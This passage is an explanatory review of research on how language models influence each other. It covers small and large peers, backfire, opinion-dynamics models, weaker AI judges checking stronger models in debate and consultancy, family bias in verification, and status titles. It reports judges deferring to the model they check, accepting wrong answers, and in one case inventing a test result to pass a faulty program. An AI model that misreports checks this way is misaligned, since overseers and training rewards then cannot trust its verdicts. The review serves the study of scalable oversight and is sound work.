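The larger models looked more persuasive on average, but most of that advantage came from pairs in which a model was paired with a copy of itself. On Sentiment, for example, Gemma 27B scored 0.96 against its own copy and Gemma 4B scored 0.63. These scores don't measure how the two sizes influence each other. When the team counted only mixed pairs, the larger models no longer had a consistent advantage.

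In the table below, the first two columns of scores are averages of the paper's detailed results for the seven types. The last column shows how much, on average, the other three models in the cross-family test influenced the large model.

| Family and task | Large moves small | Small moves large | Outsiders move large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Sarcasm | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Gemma, Commonsense | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
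| Gemma, Sentiment | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Llama, Sarcasm | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Llama, Commonsense | 0.54 | about 0.4 | 0.69 |
| Llama, Sentiment | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Qwen, Sarcasm | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Qwen, Commonsense | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Qwen, Sentiment | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

The small Gemma and Llama models matched or beat their larger relatives in four of six rows. The small Qwen model lost to its larger relative in all three of its rows.

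The first two columns have different receivers, and Gemma 27B was the easiest of the four largest models to move, whoever was arguing, so comparing the columns doesn't show that Gemma 4B argues as well as Gemma 27B. The last column keeps the receiver fixed, and in all nine rows the small relative moved the large model less than the outsiders did on average. Small models may therefore be weaker persuaders, although the outsiders also came from other families and disagreed with the large model on different items.

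Size can't be the whole explanation either. GPT-OSS 20B, the smallest model from another family, was the most persuasive peer on Sarcasm. Llama 70B was little better than Qwen 7B at persuading Qwen 72B, scoring 0.13, 0.32 and 0.32 on the three tasks, compared with 0.16, 0.24 and 0.30 for Qwen 7B. Much of Qwen 7B's failure seems to come from Qwen 72B's resistance to persuasion.

Weighting the seven types equally also exaggerates the Qwen result. In most Commonsense disagreements, Qwen 7B answered "no" and Qwen 72B answered "yes", and in those cases the two models influenced each other by similar amounts. Weighting each type by its number of cases changes the Commonsense scores from 0.55 and 0.24 to 0.32 and 0.31. The Sarcasm scores also move closer together, to 0.17 and 0.14. Qwen 72B keeps a clear lead only on Sentiment, with 0.55 against 0.24.

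The detailed scores allow a rough test of deference, comparing how a small model responds to a larger peer and to one of its own size. The test uses items on which both models in a pair had sometimes given each label. Qwen 7B moved further in response to Qwen 72B than to a copy of itself on all three tasks (0.52 against 0.42, 0.57 against 0.40, and 0.49 against 0.47). Gemma 4B did so on two of the three, and Llama 8B on none. The items differ between the two kinds of pair, and the Commonsense scores for the larger Gemma and Qwen peers rest on fewer than 40 cases each. The results are weak evidence of a preference for the larger relative in the Qwen and Gemma families, and no evidence of one in the Llama family.

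Another problem with the Llama figures is that Llama 8B's score of 0.41 on Sarcasm mostly reflects a drift towards the more common label in the second round, whatever the peer's answer. The study has no condition in which the receiver reconsiders alone, but it includes a check with peers that agree. Most models barely changed their labels in that check, but Llama 8B did on Sarcasm. On items where both Llama models had consistently given the rarer label, it abandoned that label in 83% of its second-round answers, even though its peer agreed with it. It moved by almost the same amount, 0.84, towards the more common label when the 70B model argued for it, but did not move at all when the 70B model argued for the rarer label against a consistent first answer.

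### Backfire

Sometimes a peer's argument makes the receiver hold its first answer more firmly. The team calls this backfiring, after a similar effect reported in people. It happened in about 15% of interactions on Sarcasm, 12% on Commonsense and 7% on Sentiment. The measure can detect backfiring only when the receiver gave both labels in the first round, because a model that gave the same label all ten times can't become more consistent.

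Smaller peers caused stronger backfire overall. Qwen 72B's backfiring scores on the three tasks were −0.47, −0.57 and −0.38 when its peer was Qwen 7B, and −0.29, −0.45 and −0.27 when its peer was a copy of itself. The team suggests that small models write poorer justifications, and that the receiver treats a poor justification as a reason to keep its first view.

If that is right, a large model that gives poor explanations should have the same effect. Llama 70B fits this prediction. Its explanations averaged 7 words, compared with 23 for GPT-OSS 20B, and often just restated the label. On Sarcasm, it caused even stronger backfire in Qwen 72B (−0.58) than Qwen 7B did.

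Three further tests on Sarcasm changed what the receiver saw:

| Qwen 72B as receiver, Llama 70B as peer | Influence | Backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels and both explanations | 0.13 | −0.58 |
| Both labels, no explanations | 0.53 | −0.09 |
| Only the peer's label and explanation | 0.76 | −0.03 |

Llama's answer had more influence without its explanation than with it. But this test also removed Qwen's own explanation, which left Qwen with less support for its original answer. The last row helps separate the two effects. There, the prompt keeps Llama's explanation but omits Qwen's earlier output, and the backfire almost vanishes. A weak justification therefore seems to make Qwen more likely to keep its own answer only when that answer is also in the prompt. The effect also depends on the receiving model, since Llama 70B responded to Qwen in nearly the same way under all three conditions.

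The remaining test swapped the outputs of Llama 70B and GPT-OSS 20B, so that each model saw its own label and explanation presented as the peer's, and the peer's as its own. Llama 70B then moved less towards the supposed peer (0.43 instead of 0.58), and GPT-OSS 20B moved more (0.39 instead of 0.11). Both models therefore moved more towards the answer presented as the peer's when GPT-OSS had written it. The quality of the argument mattered more than its attribution, and in this test the smaller model wrote the better argument.

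### Separating a peer's answer from its reasons

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a peer's influence comes from its stated answer and how much from its reasoning. They ran debates among three copies of one model and selected cases in which one copy, the receiver, had answered differently from at least one peer. They then tested the receiver under four conditions, showing it the peers' full messages, only their final answers, their reasoning with the final-answer line removed, or nothing from the peers. The last condition serves the same purpose as asking a model to reconsider alone.

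They measured the receiver's preference between the two answers as

$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each option just before it commits to an answer. This shows movement even when the final answer stays the same. For Qwen3.5-9B, the answer alone raised $m$ by 0.59 compared with no message, and the reasoning alone raised it by 1.31. Reasoning thus accounted for 1.31/(0.59 + 1.31), or 69%, of the combined effect. The share was 60% for Gemma 4 E4B. On questions about values and morals, it was between 66% and 70% for all three models tested.

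These are differences in log odds, so an increase of 0.59 multiplies the odds of Y against X by about 1.8, and an increase of 1.31 multiplies them by about 3.7. If a receiver considers X four times as likely as Y, the bare answer raises the odds of Y from 0.25 to 0.45 and the reasoning alone raises them to 0.93, so the receiver still prefers X in both cases. Together they raise the odds to about 1.7, and the receiver switches to Y. Adding the two effects predicts the effect of the full message well for Qwen3.5-9B but less well for the other models. The full message had a larger effect than the sum in Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller one in Gemma 4 E4B.

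The split between answers and reasons is imperfect, because an argument for Y usually reveals that its author favours Y even with the last line removed. The experiment also can't show whether a larger model's reasons are more persuasive, since every agent was a copy of the same model. It does explain how a larger model could gain influence by writing better reasons, without any special status.

Qwen 72B moved further when nobody gave reasons, which seems to contradict the finding that reasons usually help. But the reasons differed in length. Batra and colleagues used full debate responses, while Llama 70B gave Qwen about seven words. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports a third experiment, with a result between these two. Four scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer to questions from MMLU,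 a broad multiple-choice test, that the receiver had answered correctly alone. Receivers adopted the wrong answer 22.8% of the time when the peers only stated it and 24.9% when they added a one-line reason. When the peers claimed to be certain, the rate fell to 18.6%.

### Does a smaller receiver give way more easily?

In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, scores varied about twice as much between receivers as between peers, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.10. If small models are unusually easy to influence, comparisons of receivers of different sizes should therefore show it, but the results of those comparisons are mixed.

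In a master's thesis, *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, Roy (2025) tested nine models, including Qwen 1.5 chat models with 1.8, 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each model played a fictional character with a set of beliefs. It expressed its view of a statement as a distribution over five levels of agreement, then read another model's argument and gave its view again. Roy measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

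The 1.8B Qwen model was among the hardest to sway, but Phi-3-mini, another small model, was the easiest, with an average divergence of about 0.25, so small models did not all respond alike. The measure also ignores direction, so a shift away from the argued position would count as persuasion. And a very small model might barely change its view because it failed to follow the argument rather than because it resisted it.

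In the thesis, the hardest model to persuade was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with an average divergence of about 0.04. DeepSeek made it by training a Llama 3.1 8B model on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. It was harder to persuade than Llama 3.1 8B itself, so distillation does not generally make a model easier to persuade. However, the distillation also taught it to reason at length, and none of the models arguing with it was its teacher or a larger Llama, so the result leaves open whether a student defers to its own teacher.

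The results in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) might suggest that small models resist influence better. Its benchmark, KAIROS, records a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then asks the question again in a simulated quiz with three to six invented players, each of whom either repeats the model's answer or contradicts it. Accuracy fell by 6.33% for 3B models, 11.93% for 7B models and 12.17% for 14B models. These figures are relative changes (a fall from 60% to 54% counts as 10%), and they pool the released models with versions the team had trained further. For the released models alone, the average change across the four categories of question was a gain of about 2% for Qwen 2.5 3B, and losses of about 11% for the 7B model and 9% for the 14B model.

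Resistance, which Song and colleagues define as the share of initially correct answers that a model keeps, rose with model size. It went from 67.17% for Qwen 3B to 74.14% for Qwen 14B, and from 64.08% for Llama 3B to 68.05% for Llama 8B.

The small models lost less because they had fewer correct answers to lose and more wrong ones to fix. Let $p$ be a model's accuracy alone, $R$ its resistance, and $U$ the share of its wrong answers that it corrects after seeing the players. The change in accuracy is then

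$$\Delta = (1-p)\,U - p\,(1-R).$$

A smaller loss of accuracy is not evidence of greater resistance to peers, because the change also depends on how accurate the model was alone. Suppose two models respond to peers the same way, keeping 70% of their right answers and correcting 30% of their wrong ones. One scores 48% alone and the other 64%, roughly the scores of the released Qwen 3B and 14B models. The weaker model gains 15.6 points and loses 14.4, so its score rises by 1.2. The stronger one gains 10.8 and loses 19.2, so its score falls by 8.4.

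KAIROS also puts four earlier quiz rounds in the prompt, in which the players agree with the model to varying degrees. Against a plausible wrong answer, Qwen 14B kept 67.5% of its correct answers when the players had never agreed with it and 54.0% when they had always agreed. Four rounds of agreement changed resistance by more than the whole range of sizes did.

Hussain and Nielbo tested 23 open models from 19 families. Faced with four unanimous peers, the models abandoned between 1.8% and 83.7% of their correct answers on MMLU. This rate had no relation to the number of parameters a model uses per token (a correlation of +0.01), but it fell as the model's own accuracy rose (−0.64). The relation with accuracy was much stronger across the 57 MMLU subjects (−0.92), so models as a group abandoned fewer correct answers in the subjects they knew well.

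Accuracy alone doesn't explain the pattern. On SimpleQA, which asks for isolated facts, models gave up 71.0% of their correct answers, and their accuracy hardly predicted which of them would yield. Hussain and Nielbo propose that a model resists when it can check the answer, as it can with a calculation but not with a date. They tested this by asking the models to reason through each question before answering. In mathematics and the physical sciences, the models then kept 7.2 percentage points more of their correct answers and accepted 9.6 points more of their peers' corrections. In subjects that depend on recall, neither figure changed reliably.

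Some of the apparent yielding comes from lucky guesses, which make up more of a weaker model's correct answers. When Hussain and Nielbo counted only the answers that a model had kept after one peer gave a wrong answer, the correlation between yielding and accuracy on MMLU was still −0.62.

This is the best evidence that knowledge matters more than size, but it doesn't settle what happens within a family. The smallest model in the pool had 14 billion total parameters, far more than most of the small relatives in the other experiments. The size comparison also used active parameters, whereas influence in the naming game followed total size. Within a family, the larger model is usually more accurate, so a small model may yield more often than its larger relative because it can check less.

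### A stubborn small model against a pliable large one

The Friedkin–Johnsen model gives a simple account of how a stubborn receiver can determine what a group ends up believing. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published it in 1990 to describe changes of opinion among people, and Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, apply it to language models. Each agent $i$ starts with a belief $s_i$, such as the probability that option C is correct. After each exchange, its belief $b_i$ becomes

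$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\Big[\alpha_i b_i(t) + (1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,b_j(t)\Big].$$

The stubbornness $\gamma_i$ is the weight that agent $i$ keeps on its original belief, however long the discussion lasts. The retention $\alpha_i$ divides the remaining weight between the agent's current belief and those of its peers. The influence weight $w_{ij}$ is the share of the peers' weight that goes to agent $j$, so each agent's influence weights add up to 1. With only two agents, each has a single peer, so both influence weights equal 1.

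Suppose a large model gives option C a probability of 0.90 and a small one gives it 0.20. The small model is stubborn ($\gamma = 0.6$), the large one is not ($\gamma = 0.1$), and both have a retention of 0.5. The rule becomes

$$b_{\text{small}}(t+1) = 0.12 + 0.2\,b_{\text{small}}(t) + 0.2\,b_{\text{large}}(t),$$

$$b_{\text{large}}(t+1) = 0.09 + 0.45\,b_{\text{large}}(t) + 0.45\,b_{\text{small}}(t).$$

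| Exchanges | Small model's belief in C | Large model's belief in C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.340 | 0.585 |
| 2 | 0.305 | 0.506 |
| 3 | 0.282 | 0.455 |
| Final level | 0.240 | 0.360 |

After three exchanges the large model no longer favours C. At the end, the average of the two beliefs is 0.30, which puts six-sevenths of the weight on the small model's starting belief and one-seventh on the large model's. If both had a stubbornness of 0.6, they would settle at different beliefs, 0.34 and 0.76. The equation has no term for size, so a larger model gains influence only if it is more stubborn or if its peers attend to it more. The Llama pair on Sentiment resembles the example, since the 8B model moved the larger model by 0.46 and was moved by only 0.26.

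The equation can't produce backfire. Every new belief is a weighted average of earlier ones, so with two agents it always stays between the two starting beliefs. Qwen 72B often moved away from its peer, and representing that would require a negative influence weight, which the equation doesn't allow.

Stubbornness may not be a fixed property of a model either. When Bause and colleagues fitted the equation to discussions among GPT-5.4 Mini agents, the values changed from question to question, and agents that were more confident than their peers tended to have more influence. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, by contrast, found that the models that answered most consistently alone were often the easiest to influence. Gemma 27B gave the same label in all ten tries on about 98% of the Sarcasm items, yet it had the highest susceptibility of any receiver, at 0.89. Both findings can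 hold because the first compares agents on the same question and the second compares whole models. A confident answer may be more influential among agents built on one model, while the same degree of consistency means something different in Gemma than in Qwen.

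## Smaller models judging a larger relative's answers

When a smaller model checks a larger model's answers, its judgment may determine whether an answer reaches a user or whether the larger model gets a reward for it in training. Deference is more harmful in training, because a larger model rewarded for wrong answers learns to produce more of them.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this kind of check with five pairs of related models. Several of the weaker models accepted a large share of wrong answers, but deference explains only part of this.

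### Consultancy and debate

In consultancy, the judge sees only one model's argument for an answer, while in debate a second model can object. In the version Elasky and colleagues used, a proposer solves a task and defends its solution. A critic, a second copy of the same model, agrees or disagrees and gives its reasons. The judge is a weaker model that accepts or rejects the solution. In two shorter versions, the judge sees either the solution alone or the solution with the critic's opening assessment.

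The team used 976 programming problems, where a solution is correct if it passes hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a model has to infer a rule from example grids and produce a new grid with no errors.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Difference between them | Solved alone (proposer, judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | Size (3.5 times) | 73.7%, 65.2% |
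| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | Size (6 times) | 67.7%, 59.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | Size (about 9 times) and generation | 65.2%, 52.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | ARC | Product tier and generation, sizes secret | 62.5%, 12.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | ARC | Generation, sizes secret | 60.5%, 28.8% |

Only the Qwen3.5-122B/35B and gpt-oss pairs differ in size alone. Opus 4.5 preceded Opus 4.6 and may not be smaller, so the Opus pair is better evidence about weaker judges than about smaller ones.

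Most of the proposers' answers were right, so a judge that accepted everything would look fairly accurate. Elasky and colleagues therefore scored the judges by macro-F1. For the verdict "correct", the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of correct answers accepted, $FP$ the number of wrong answers accepted and $FN$ the number of correct answers rejected. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent one for the verdict "wrong". A judge that accepted every answer from Qwen3.5-122B would be right 73.7% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.42.

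Debate raised macro-F1 over consultancy by 14.0 points for both the Qwen3.5-122B/35B and Gemini pairs, and by 15.7 points for the Opus pair. It made no detectable difference for gpt-oss (+1.4) or Qwen3.5-35B/Qwen3-4B (−0.2).

### What happens when the larger model argues its case

Macro-F1 doesn't show whether a judge erred more by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting correct ones. The acceptance rates below, derived from the paper's error counts, do show this. Each cell gives the share of correct answers the judge accepted, then the share of wrong answers it accepted.

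| Proposer and judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 94%, 65% | 95%, 61% | 95%, 30% | 95%, 33% |
| gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 95%, 40% | 93%, 42% | 95%, 46% | 95%, 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 79%, 32% | 84%, 38% | 83%, 32% | 88%, 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 83%, 36% | 99%, 49% | 100%, 24% | 100%, 22% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 65%, 40% | 96%, 70% | 99%, 49% | 99%, 47% |

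The Gemini row is approximate because the proposer sometimes gave different answers in consultancy than in the other formats. The consultancy figures for Qwen3-4B cover about 150 more problems than the rest of its row.

A judge can accept many wrong answers without deferring. Qwen3.5-35B accepted 65% of wrong programs before the larger model had argued for them, and it may simply have missed the bugs. A better sign of influence is how much acceptance changes when the proposer adds an argument to the same answer.

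That change was large for Opus 4.5, whose acceptance of correct answers rose from 65% to 96% and of wrong answers from 40% to 70%. Both rose by about 30 points, so the argument barely helped the judge tell right answers from wrong ones. The error rate still fell, from 37.0% to 30.3%, because more of the answers were right than wrong. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the argument changed 35% of the judge's verdicts, while adding rebuttals to a debate changed only 6%.

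This is the clearest sign of deference in the study, and it comes from a pair that may not differ in size. Among the other judges, acceptances rose by a net 10 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 6 for Qwen3-4B, and barely changed for Qwen3.5-35B and gpt-oss-20B. The two judges whose acceptances rose most could also solve the fewest tasks alone. That fits Hussain and Nielbo's proposal that a model resists when it can check an answer. However, both of these judges worked on ARC puzzles and the other three worked on code, so the type of task could also explain the difference.

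In one ARC transcript, Opus 4.5, acting as judge, appeared to check Opus 4.6's answer without testing it. Opus 4.6 had produced a grid with 165 wrong cells and described it as four quadrants, some of them mirror images of the input. Opus 4.5 confirmed rows that fitted this description and accepted the grid. It never tried the description on a training example of the same size, where the description fails. Elasky and colleagues call this frame inheritance and found it in 89 to 100% of the wrong ARC answers that judges accepted.

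### What a critic changes

When Opus 4.5 saw the critic's opening assessment as well as the answer, it accepted 24 more of the 72 correct answers (33.3 percentage points) and 4 more of the 47 wrong ones (8.5 points). Without the assessment, it had deferred too little, rejecting a third of the correct answers to puzzles it mostly couldn't solve.

Whether the critic makes this judge more or less trusting depends on what the judge would otherwise have seen. Under consultancy, where it heard only the proposer, Opus 4.5 accepted 70% of wrong answers, compared with 47% after a full debate. Its acceptance of correct answers stayed near 100%.

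For Qwen3.5-35B, the critic's opening lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 35.0 points and raised acceptance of correct ones by only 1.8, so nearly all the gain came from rejecting wrong answers. For Gemini 3 Flash, Elasky and colleagues report that acceptance fell by 20.5 points for wrong answers and rose by 12.3 for correct ones. Their error counts imply a smaller fall and a larger rise, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The Gemini judge's gain over consultancy, though, also came almost entirely from rejecting wrong answers.

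A judge that rejects more of the proposer's mistakes may still be deferring to the larger model, which is also the critic. In all three pairs that gained from debate, the judge's final verdicts were close to the critic's. As critic, Opus 4.6 endorsed 97% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones, and after the debate the judge, Opus 4.5, accepted 99% and 47%. The Gemini critic endorsed 99% and 22%, and its judge accepted 100% and 22%. A judge would produce much the same figures whether it copied the critic or checked the critic's claims and found most of them sound.

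Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review the judges' reasoning to tell copying from checking. In full debates, the judge had done its own checking in 98% of correct verdicts for Qwen3.5-35B, 91% for Gemini 3 Flash and 100% for Opus 4.5. In one programming task, Qwen3.5-35B first accepted a faulty program after rerunning the sample inputs. The critic then pointed to a lower bound that the program ignored, and the judge found the error by building a three-node test case that neither debater had tried. Only one model reviewed the reasoning, and no human checked its labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

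Qwen3.5-35B could also overrule both speakers. In one debate, the proposer and critic correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge rejected it because of a bug that did not exist.

### How much the prompt and the judge's ability matter

Some of Qwen3.5-35B's leniency came from its instructions. Under the original prompt, the judge had to treat the proposer's defence as biased. But it also needed a concrete failing input to reject a program, and was supposed to lean towards acceptance when in doubt. When Elasky and colleagues removed these two requirements, macro-F1 in consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.774, and the benefit of debate shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3.

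They suggest that the longer prompt had led the judge to overrule correct proposers, but that can't be the whole explanation. Under the original prompt, wrongful rejections made up only 3.5% of the judge's consultancy verdicts, and removing all of them would raise macro-F1 to only about 0.73. The judge must also have rejected more wrong programs under the simpler prompt. The same change didn't help every model family. It lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, partly by causing badly formatted verdicts.

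The judge's ability mattered more than the prompt. With the original prompt and Qwen3.5-122B as the judge, macro-F1 in consultancy was 0.805. This judge was the same model as the proposer, so it should have done worse than the 35B judge if relatedness were the main cause of the smaller model's errors. In debate, where there was also a critic, the two judges scored about the same, 0.833 for the 35B and 0.837 for the 122B.

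### Whether a size gap explains the two pairs that gained nothing

The gpt-oss and Qwen3.5-35B/Qwen3-4B pairs have the largest known size ratios in the study, about 6 and 9, compared with 3.5 for Qwen3.5-122B/35B. Perhaps a judge much smaller than the debaters stops checking their claims and accepts them. The reviews of the judges' reasoning support this. gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy but only 31% in debate. For Qwen3-4B, the share fell from 67% to 53%.

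In one debate, the critic correctly warned that a program by gpt-oss-120B failed when the input was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of test results that credited the program with a special case for zero that was not in the code. The judge then accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

Deference explains the verdicts of gpt-oss-20B less well. As critic, gpt-oss-120B endorsed 53% of wrong answers. As judge, gpt-oss-20B accepted 40% of them when it saw the answer alone and 42% in full debates, whereas a judge that copied the critic would have moved towards 53%. It did less checking in the debates but did not become much more lenient. Elasky and colleagues give a simpler explanation for the lack of a gain: the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so following it couldn't help. The critic for Qwen3-4B also had almost no advantage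 over its judge, at 0.7 points in macro-F1.

Qwen3-4B shows some sign of deference. When the two larger speakers added rebuttals, 104 of its 988 verdicts changed from rejection to acceptance, and only 28 changed the other way. Its acceptance rate rose more for wrong answers (from 32% to 43%) than for correct ones (from 83% to 88%).

The gap in solve rates doesn't explain which pairs gained from debate. Qwen3.5-122B/35B gained with a gap of 8.5 points, but gpt-oss didn't gain with a gap of 8.7. Both ARC pairs had much larger gaps and gained. Among the three code pairs, the ratio of parameter counts separates the one that gained from the two that didn't, but so does the judge's own ability. The only judge of the three that gained was also the largest and the best at solving the problems alone.

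### One Claude judge among several families

All of these judges came from the same developer as the proposer, so the experiment can't show whether they would have treated a proposer from another developer differently. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had judges from several model families read debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about scientific and technological developments, one true and one false in each pair. A judge first chose a statement on its own, then chose again after reading a debate in which each copy defended the statement it was assigned.

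The Claude judge was Sonnet 4, an older and less capable model whose size is also undisclosed. The table shows the results for the five commercial judges when the prompt gave them no prior belief about the topic. The last two columns are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
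| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 17 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 2 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 11 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 11 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0 | 6 |

Claude Sonnet 4 lost the most accuracy of the five, although the loss was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068). It changed about as many answers as Gemini 2.5 Pro (22 compared with 21), but more of its changes were from right to wrong. These figures can't show deference to Opus 4.5, because Opus 4.5 argued for both sides, so the judge agreed with one copy and rejected the other whichever statement it chose.

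Three small open models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, also lost accuracy, but much of that loss depended on the order of the arguments. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect in the runs where Carro and colleagues tested for one.

Consultancy is a better test of deference, because Opus 4.5 defends only one statement. Carro and colleagues ran it once for each statement in a pair, so the consultant defended a falsehood about half the time. A judge that always adopted the consultant's view would therefore be right 50% of the time. Suppose a judge adopts that view in a share $d$ of cases, whatever it thought before, and otherwise keeps its own answer. If its accuracy is $a$ before the consultancy, its accuracy afterwards is

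$$a' = (1-d)\,a + 0.5\,d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = \frac{a - a'}{a - 0.5}.$$

Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 84.4% to 76.6%, which gives a $d$ of about 23%. In other runs, the prompt gave the judge a true or false belief about the general topic. The judge fell from 92% to 75% with a true belief ($d$ of about 40%) and rose from 11% to 21% with a false one ($d$ of about 26%). Carro and colleagues also interpret this movement towards 50% as a sign that the judge deferred to the only advocate it heard, whatever its starting belief. However, the prompt instructed the judge to answer from its assigned perspective but revise its view if it met strong reasons, which complicates that interpretation.

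In debates, the same prompted beliefs had the opposite effect, and the judge ended up closer to the belief it had been given after hearing two opposing advocates. Claude's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, so the effect isn't limited to judges from the debaters' family.

Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that judged consultancies. GPT-5.2 or Gemini might have deferred to a lone Opus 4.5 just as often, or more. Even if they had deferred less, a single Claude judge would be weak evidence about families, because Sonnet 4 also differs from the other judges in age, ability and training. A proper test would have Claude and GPT judges each hear a Claude and a GPT consultant defend the same statements. A family effect would appear if each judge deferred to the consultant from its own family more than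 the other judge did.

### Do judges accept more errors from their own family?

Some verification studies compare model families, but they don't single out small models judging larger relatives. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models tend to accept wrong solutions when they check their own work or that of their family. Verifiers accepted more wrong solutions when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's, even across families. Similarity may therefore matter more than family membership, either because similar models share errors or because they prefer familiar text. For the same reason, *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cautions against treating a judge's agreement with a related model as independent verification.

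The bias isn't universal. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) measured how often judges accepted incorrect proofs about computer programs. GPT-5 mini accepted them 0.8 percentage points less often from its own family than from others, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 were also stricter with their own families. GPT-5.2 accepted no incorrect proofs from any family.

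## Telling a model that its partner ranks higher

Developers who combine several models often give them ranks. They might call one agent the team leader and another the assistant, or tell a small model that it is consulting an expert. The small model could then defer to the larger one because of its title rather than its answer or reasons.

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), a master's thesis at Columbia University, tested how titles affect two OpenAI models. Their main effect was to make the model called senior keep its own answer. Barkett also concludes that differences in ability matter more than differences in rank, but the thesis's figures don't support this.

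### Rating film reviews with a partner

The design follows a 1972 experiment by the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues, in which pairs of Air Force personnel judged whether rectangles contained more black or more white. Both members of each pair were enlisted, but the experimenters led each to believe their partner held a different rank. Those who thought their partner outranked them gave up their first choice more often.

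In Barkett's version, two models go through four phases:

1. Each model rates the same film review from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive), without seeing the other's rating.
2. The program introduces the partner, with or without a description of its status.
3. It shows each model both ratings.
4. It asks each model for a final rating. The prompt describes taking the partner's view into account as legitimate and valuable, and adds that the first and final ratings don't have to match.

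A model counts as deferring if its rating moves by more than 0.01 towards the partner's first rating. By this measure, a move from 0.80 to 0.82 counts as much as one from 0.20 to 0.80. Both models can also count as deferring in the same trial if their ratings move towards each other, which most people would call a compromise.

In the main experiment, the models' instructions made one the "senior expert and team leader" and the other the "junior trainee", and stated whose judgement took precedence. In an earlier pilot, the instructions had listed only credentials and expertise, and the gap between the two models was just 6 percentage points (p = 0.23). Barkett infers that the models respond more to instructions about authority than to signs of prestige. If so, the experiment measures obedience to the prompt more than respect for a partner.

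The table shows how often each model moved towards its partner:

| Pair and status | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano (senior), GPT-4.1-nano (junior) | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-nano (equal status) | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano (senior), GPT-3.5-turbo (junior) | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-3.5-turbo (equal status) | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-3.5-turbo (no status given) | 75.8% | 75.4% |
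| GPT-4.1-nano (junior), GPT-3.5-turbo (senior) | 77.1% | 74.1% |

The methods chapter gives 50 trials per condition, while the results report about 498. The published confidence intervals fit the larger number.

### Does ability outweigh rank?

The titles clearly had an effect between two copies of GPT-4.1-nano. The copies had the same ability and received the same two ratings in each trial, so neither ability nor the ratings can explain the 35-point gap.

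The claim about ability rests on a different comparison. With equal status, GPT-3.5-turbo moved in 77.9% of trials when its partner was GPT-4.1-nano, while GPT-4.1-nano moved in 44.1% when its partner was its own copy. Barkett attributes the 33.8-point difference to the weaker model facing a stronger one. But this compares two different models, and GPT-4.1-nano's rate rose by almost as much when its partner was weaker, from 42.5% with its own copy to 75.7% with GPT-3.5-turbo.

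In the mixed pair, the weaker and stronger models moved at similar rates. The rates were 2.2 points apart with equal status, and 0.4 points apart in the other direction with no status given. If ability alone created a hierarchy, the weaker model should have moved much more often.

The models also had no obvious way to compare their abilities. The prompts didn't name the partner's model, and each model saw only a number from the other. The thesis suggests that the models represent their relative ability, but doesn't identify what they could have based this on.

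The thesis also doesn't show that GPT-4.1-nano was better at this task. It bases the ranking on the models' input and output length limits, and doesn't report how accurately either model rated reviews. The two models also come from different generations, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed their sizes or any distillation between them. The pair therefore can't serve as an example of a student and its teacher, or even of a small model and a larger one.

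### How often the first ratings differed

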